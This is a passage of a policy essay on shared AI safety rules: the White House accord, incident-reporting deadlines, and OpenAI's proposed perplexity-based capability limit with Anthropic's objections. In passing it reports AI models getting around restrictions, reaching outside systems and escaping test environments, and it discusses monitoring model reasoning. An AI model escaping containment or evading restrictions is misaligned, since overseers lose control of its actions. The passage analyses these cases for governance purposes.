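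Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The government's task force is the obvious candidate to interpret the accord. The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The companies already negotiate with it, and it could publish rulings on questions such as what makes an auditor independent.

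But Hadfield and Weingast wanted an interpreter with no stake in the outcome. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump also promised not to "stifle" AI on the day of the signing. A task force that answered to him might hesitate to announce that a leading American company had broken a pledge.

The accord may still lead to firmer rules. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Even before that happens, a company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls could face the kind of deception claim that several states have already brought against OpenAI.

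### Reporting misaligned behaviour

Incident reports may be easier to standardise than safety controls. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a scheme with deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, aiming to inform shared standards. For now, OpenAI applies the scheme only to itself and no outside body interprets it, so it has the same weaknesses as a developer's own framework. Other developers could adopt the deadlines fairly easily, but they would also need a common definition of what to report.

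A deadline for disclosing incidents doesn't help if a company and its readers disagree about which incidents it should disclose. California's allegation that OpenAI disclosed only some of its losses of control illustrates this problem.

Suppose two companies each have 80 incidents in which a model gets around a restriction, and in 20 of them the model reaches a system outside the company. Both companies follow their own rules, but one reports all 80 incidents and the other reports only the 20. The more open company would look four times as dangerous, and a customer who punished it would discourage disclosure.

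A shared definition of an incident would have to cover near misses as well as harm. The European deadlines depend mostly on how much damage an incident caused, so they might never apply to a model that escaped its test environment but did no damage. Other developers could still find that incident the most useful one to hear about.

### One number for every developer

Europe's code and the White House accord both let each company set its own danger threshold. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to set a shared one. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, "and other measurements". They would not go past the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written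 reasoning for signs of trouble.

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the broader case on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Faisal (2026) quotes their reasoning in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

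#### How perplexity works

A language model processes text in fragments called tokens, which are often parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n correct tokens. Here it is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

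OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which it calls loss. The first model's loss is about 1.39 and the second's is about 0.69. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed loss.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019. OpenAI measures models after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, and since GPT-3.5 it has used internal code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (perplexity 2.7). Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (perplexity 2.1), and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (perplexity about 2).

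The main attraction is that a developer doesn't need to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. Pachocki argues that surprising abilities mostly emerge as models get better at this kind of prediction, and admits not knowing what the next ones will be. A test for help with biological weapons could miss a danger nobody had thought of, but the model's loss would still fall.

#### Whose tokens, and whose code?

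The first difficulty is comparing one company's score with another's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out on the day of the proposal that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This spreads the total uncertainty about a sentence over more tokens, which lowers the score for each token.

In the example above, the first model gave the whole line a probability of 1/64. Suppose another model gives the line the same probability but splits it into six tokens instead of three.

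| | Three tokens | Six tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole line | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |
| Loss per token | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Loss per character, if the line has 12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two models predicted the line equally well, but by loss per token, the second would be inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities and the first would be far outside it. Measuring loss per character removes the discrepancy, as the last row shows. A rule that specified loss per token would have contained a serious error that a short calculation could reveal.

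Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December. He published his own company's loss curve but warned that outsiders couldn't compare it with OpenAI's, because each company tests its models on its own code. Some code is more repetitive and therefore easier to predict, and measuring loss per character wouldn't fix that. The companies would need a common test and would have to keep it secret, because a model trained on it would get an unrealistically low loss. An outside body could hold the test and run it on every company's models, but OpenAI's two essays don't propose one. Kaplan raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

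#### Two models with the same score

Kaplan's other objection is that a limit based on loss alone would miss some differences in capability, even with a perfect common test. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, both have a loss of about 0.904, so such a limit would treat them as equally capable. But on Anthropic's internal index of capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

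This also makes the measure easy to game. A company near the limit could stop pretraining just short of it and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning. Its loss would stay the same while its model became more capable. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", so the limit could make matters worse even if everyone obeyed it.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is strong evidence against a limit based on perplexity alone, although outsiders can't check Anthropic's index. It is weaker evidence against what Pachocki wrote, which allowed for other measurements too. Developers could limit loss and reinforcement learning together, but that would be more like a framework than a single number, because they would have to agree on how to measure reinforcement learning and whether a company could trade some of one for more of the other.

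Perplexity might work better as a trigger for extra tests than as a rule for when developers must stop. The EU's AI Act already uses a crude measure, the amount of computation used to train a model, to decide whether extra duties apply, but not whether the developer must stop. A slightly wrong threshold for testing would put some harmless models through extra tests, while a slightly wrong threshold for stopping would block useful models or let dangerous ones through. Companies would also have much more reason to game a threshold that could make them stop.

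### How the candidates compare

The table shows how the candidates meant to cover more than one developer do on the six tests. The perplexity limit is judged in the form Pachocki proposed.

| Test | EU safety chapter | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The text is, but most company reports aren't | Yes | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic have published scores, but their test code is private |
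| One clear answer | On deadlines, not on acceptable risk | No rule to break | On dates, not on the quality of controls | Within one company, not between companies |
| Recognised interpreter | The AI Office, then the courts | None | None yet | None proposed |
| Stable | Fairly, since a law stands behind it | Members can revise it | Too new to tell | Meant to change as safety improves |
| Applies alike to all | Same procedures, different risk tiers | Each member chooses | Same four layers, different standards | Not until companies share a test |
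| Acceptable | Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused | To its members | Six companies signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not | Anthropic disputes the measure |

Of the four, only the EU chapter has an interpreter that can punish violations. An outsider can't use any of the four to determine which models are too dangerous to release.

### What a single rule gains and loses

A single rule would make developers much easier to compare, because customers could learn one text instead of a dozen, and a newspaper could run the same headline about three companies only if all three had committed the same violation. A developer also couldn't gain from writing vague promises, because it wouldn't write its own. Other developers would learn from each decided case what the rule allows.

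These benefits depend on everyone accepting a rule that is worth having. Suppose four companies are willing to promise outside testers at most 30, 20, 10 and 5 days of testing, respectively. The longest period they would all sign is 5 days. The first three could agree on 10 days without the fourth, but the rule would then not cover the company that tests least.

A 5-day minimum still lets companies promise more, but those that would have done so may start to treat 5 days as normal. If the first three companies cut their testing to 5 days, the average would fall from about 16 days to 5, and all four could say they met the industry standard.

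Companies' behaviour so far only partly fits this worry. Meta refused to sign the European code, which has deadlines and is backed by a regulator, yet its chief executive reportedly drafted the looser American accord. But Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code and stayed out of the accord, so companies don't simply sign whichever agreement is least demanding. This is probably because the European code has a law behind it, so a company gains less by refusing to sign and has less power to weaken the common rule. Meta also cited legal uncertainty among its objections to the code, so its refusal doesn't clearly show how strict a rule it would accept.

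Shared rules are also harder to correct. Anthropic could lengthen its own testing interval when the short one worked badly. Under a shared rule, it would have had to persuade its rivals first, and some of them might have suspected that it wanted an easier rule for its next model. The cotton trade could live with amendments that took two years, but AI models are released much faster than that, and OpenAI released the first version of o1 only four months after GPT-4o.

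Those two models also show the risk of settling on a measure too early. Suppose developers had agreed in mid-2024 not to let any model's loss fall below 0.90. GPT-4o would have been just within the limit. o1, released that autumn, would also have been within it despite being far more capable, so critics would have had no breach to point to. The rule would have been clear and public but would have missed the main way models improved that year.

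A shared test can also cause every company to miss the same danger. If three companies use different tests, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of detecting a new danger, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will detect it. If all three use the same test, the chance is 70 per cent. The advantage of using different tests is smaller if the tests resemble each other, and it disappears if the company that finds the danger doesn't warn the others. This is a reason to standardise how companies report dangers before standardising their tests.

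### A few fixed duties for everyone

A compromise would set a few plain duties for all developers and let each developer choose the rest. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and the Hugging Face escape suggest what those shared duties might be.

| Duty for every developer | What each developer still decides |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety report by the day outsiders can first use a new model, whatever the company calls the release | Which tests to run and what results it can accept |
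| Give a model no route to the internet during hacking tests | How else to contain it |
| Tell a named agency within five days if a model enters an outside system without permission | How to fix the problem |
| Give 90 days' notice before loosening a safety framework | What the framework contains |
| Have an outside auditor publish a yearly verdict on whether the company followed its framework | Who the auditor is, from an approved list |

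Each duty specifies an act and when it is required, so audiences could agree on most breaches without first agreeing about risk. Companies have already accepted some of these duties. Signatories of the European code have agreed to deadlines for reporting incidents, and the six companies in the accord have agreed to hire auditors. Requiring the auditors to publish a verdict would go further, but it would be a much smaller step than accepting a common limit on capability.

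The last duty also connects the common rule to the promises that each developer writes for itself. An auditor's verdict would save customers from having to read a dozen frameworks. But a board with members from outside the industry might still have to settle disputes over interpretation, as the Board of Appeals did in the cotton trade.

A developer could perform all five duties and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons. Rules about reports and notice periods are easy to enforce partly because they don't govern the hardest decision, which is whether a model is safe enough to release. Worse, a clean record on the easy duties might reassure customers about a risk that nobody had measured. A sixth fixed duty would help a little by forbidding developers to release a model that has crossed their own published threshold unless the safeguards their framework requires are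 in place. But a company could still set that threshold too high.

Fixed duties could at least produce the evidence needed to set a better common threshold. Every developer could submit each new model to the same secret prediction test and publish its loss per character, along with the computing power used for reinforcement learning. At first, no developer would have to stop at any particular figure. After several generations of models, developers and regulators could check whether the loss had fallen before dangerous abilities appeared, and only then decide whether to base a limit on it.
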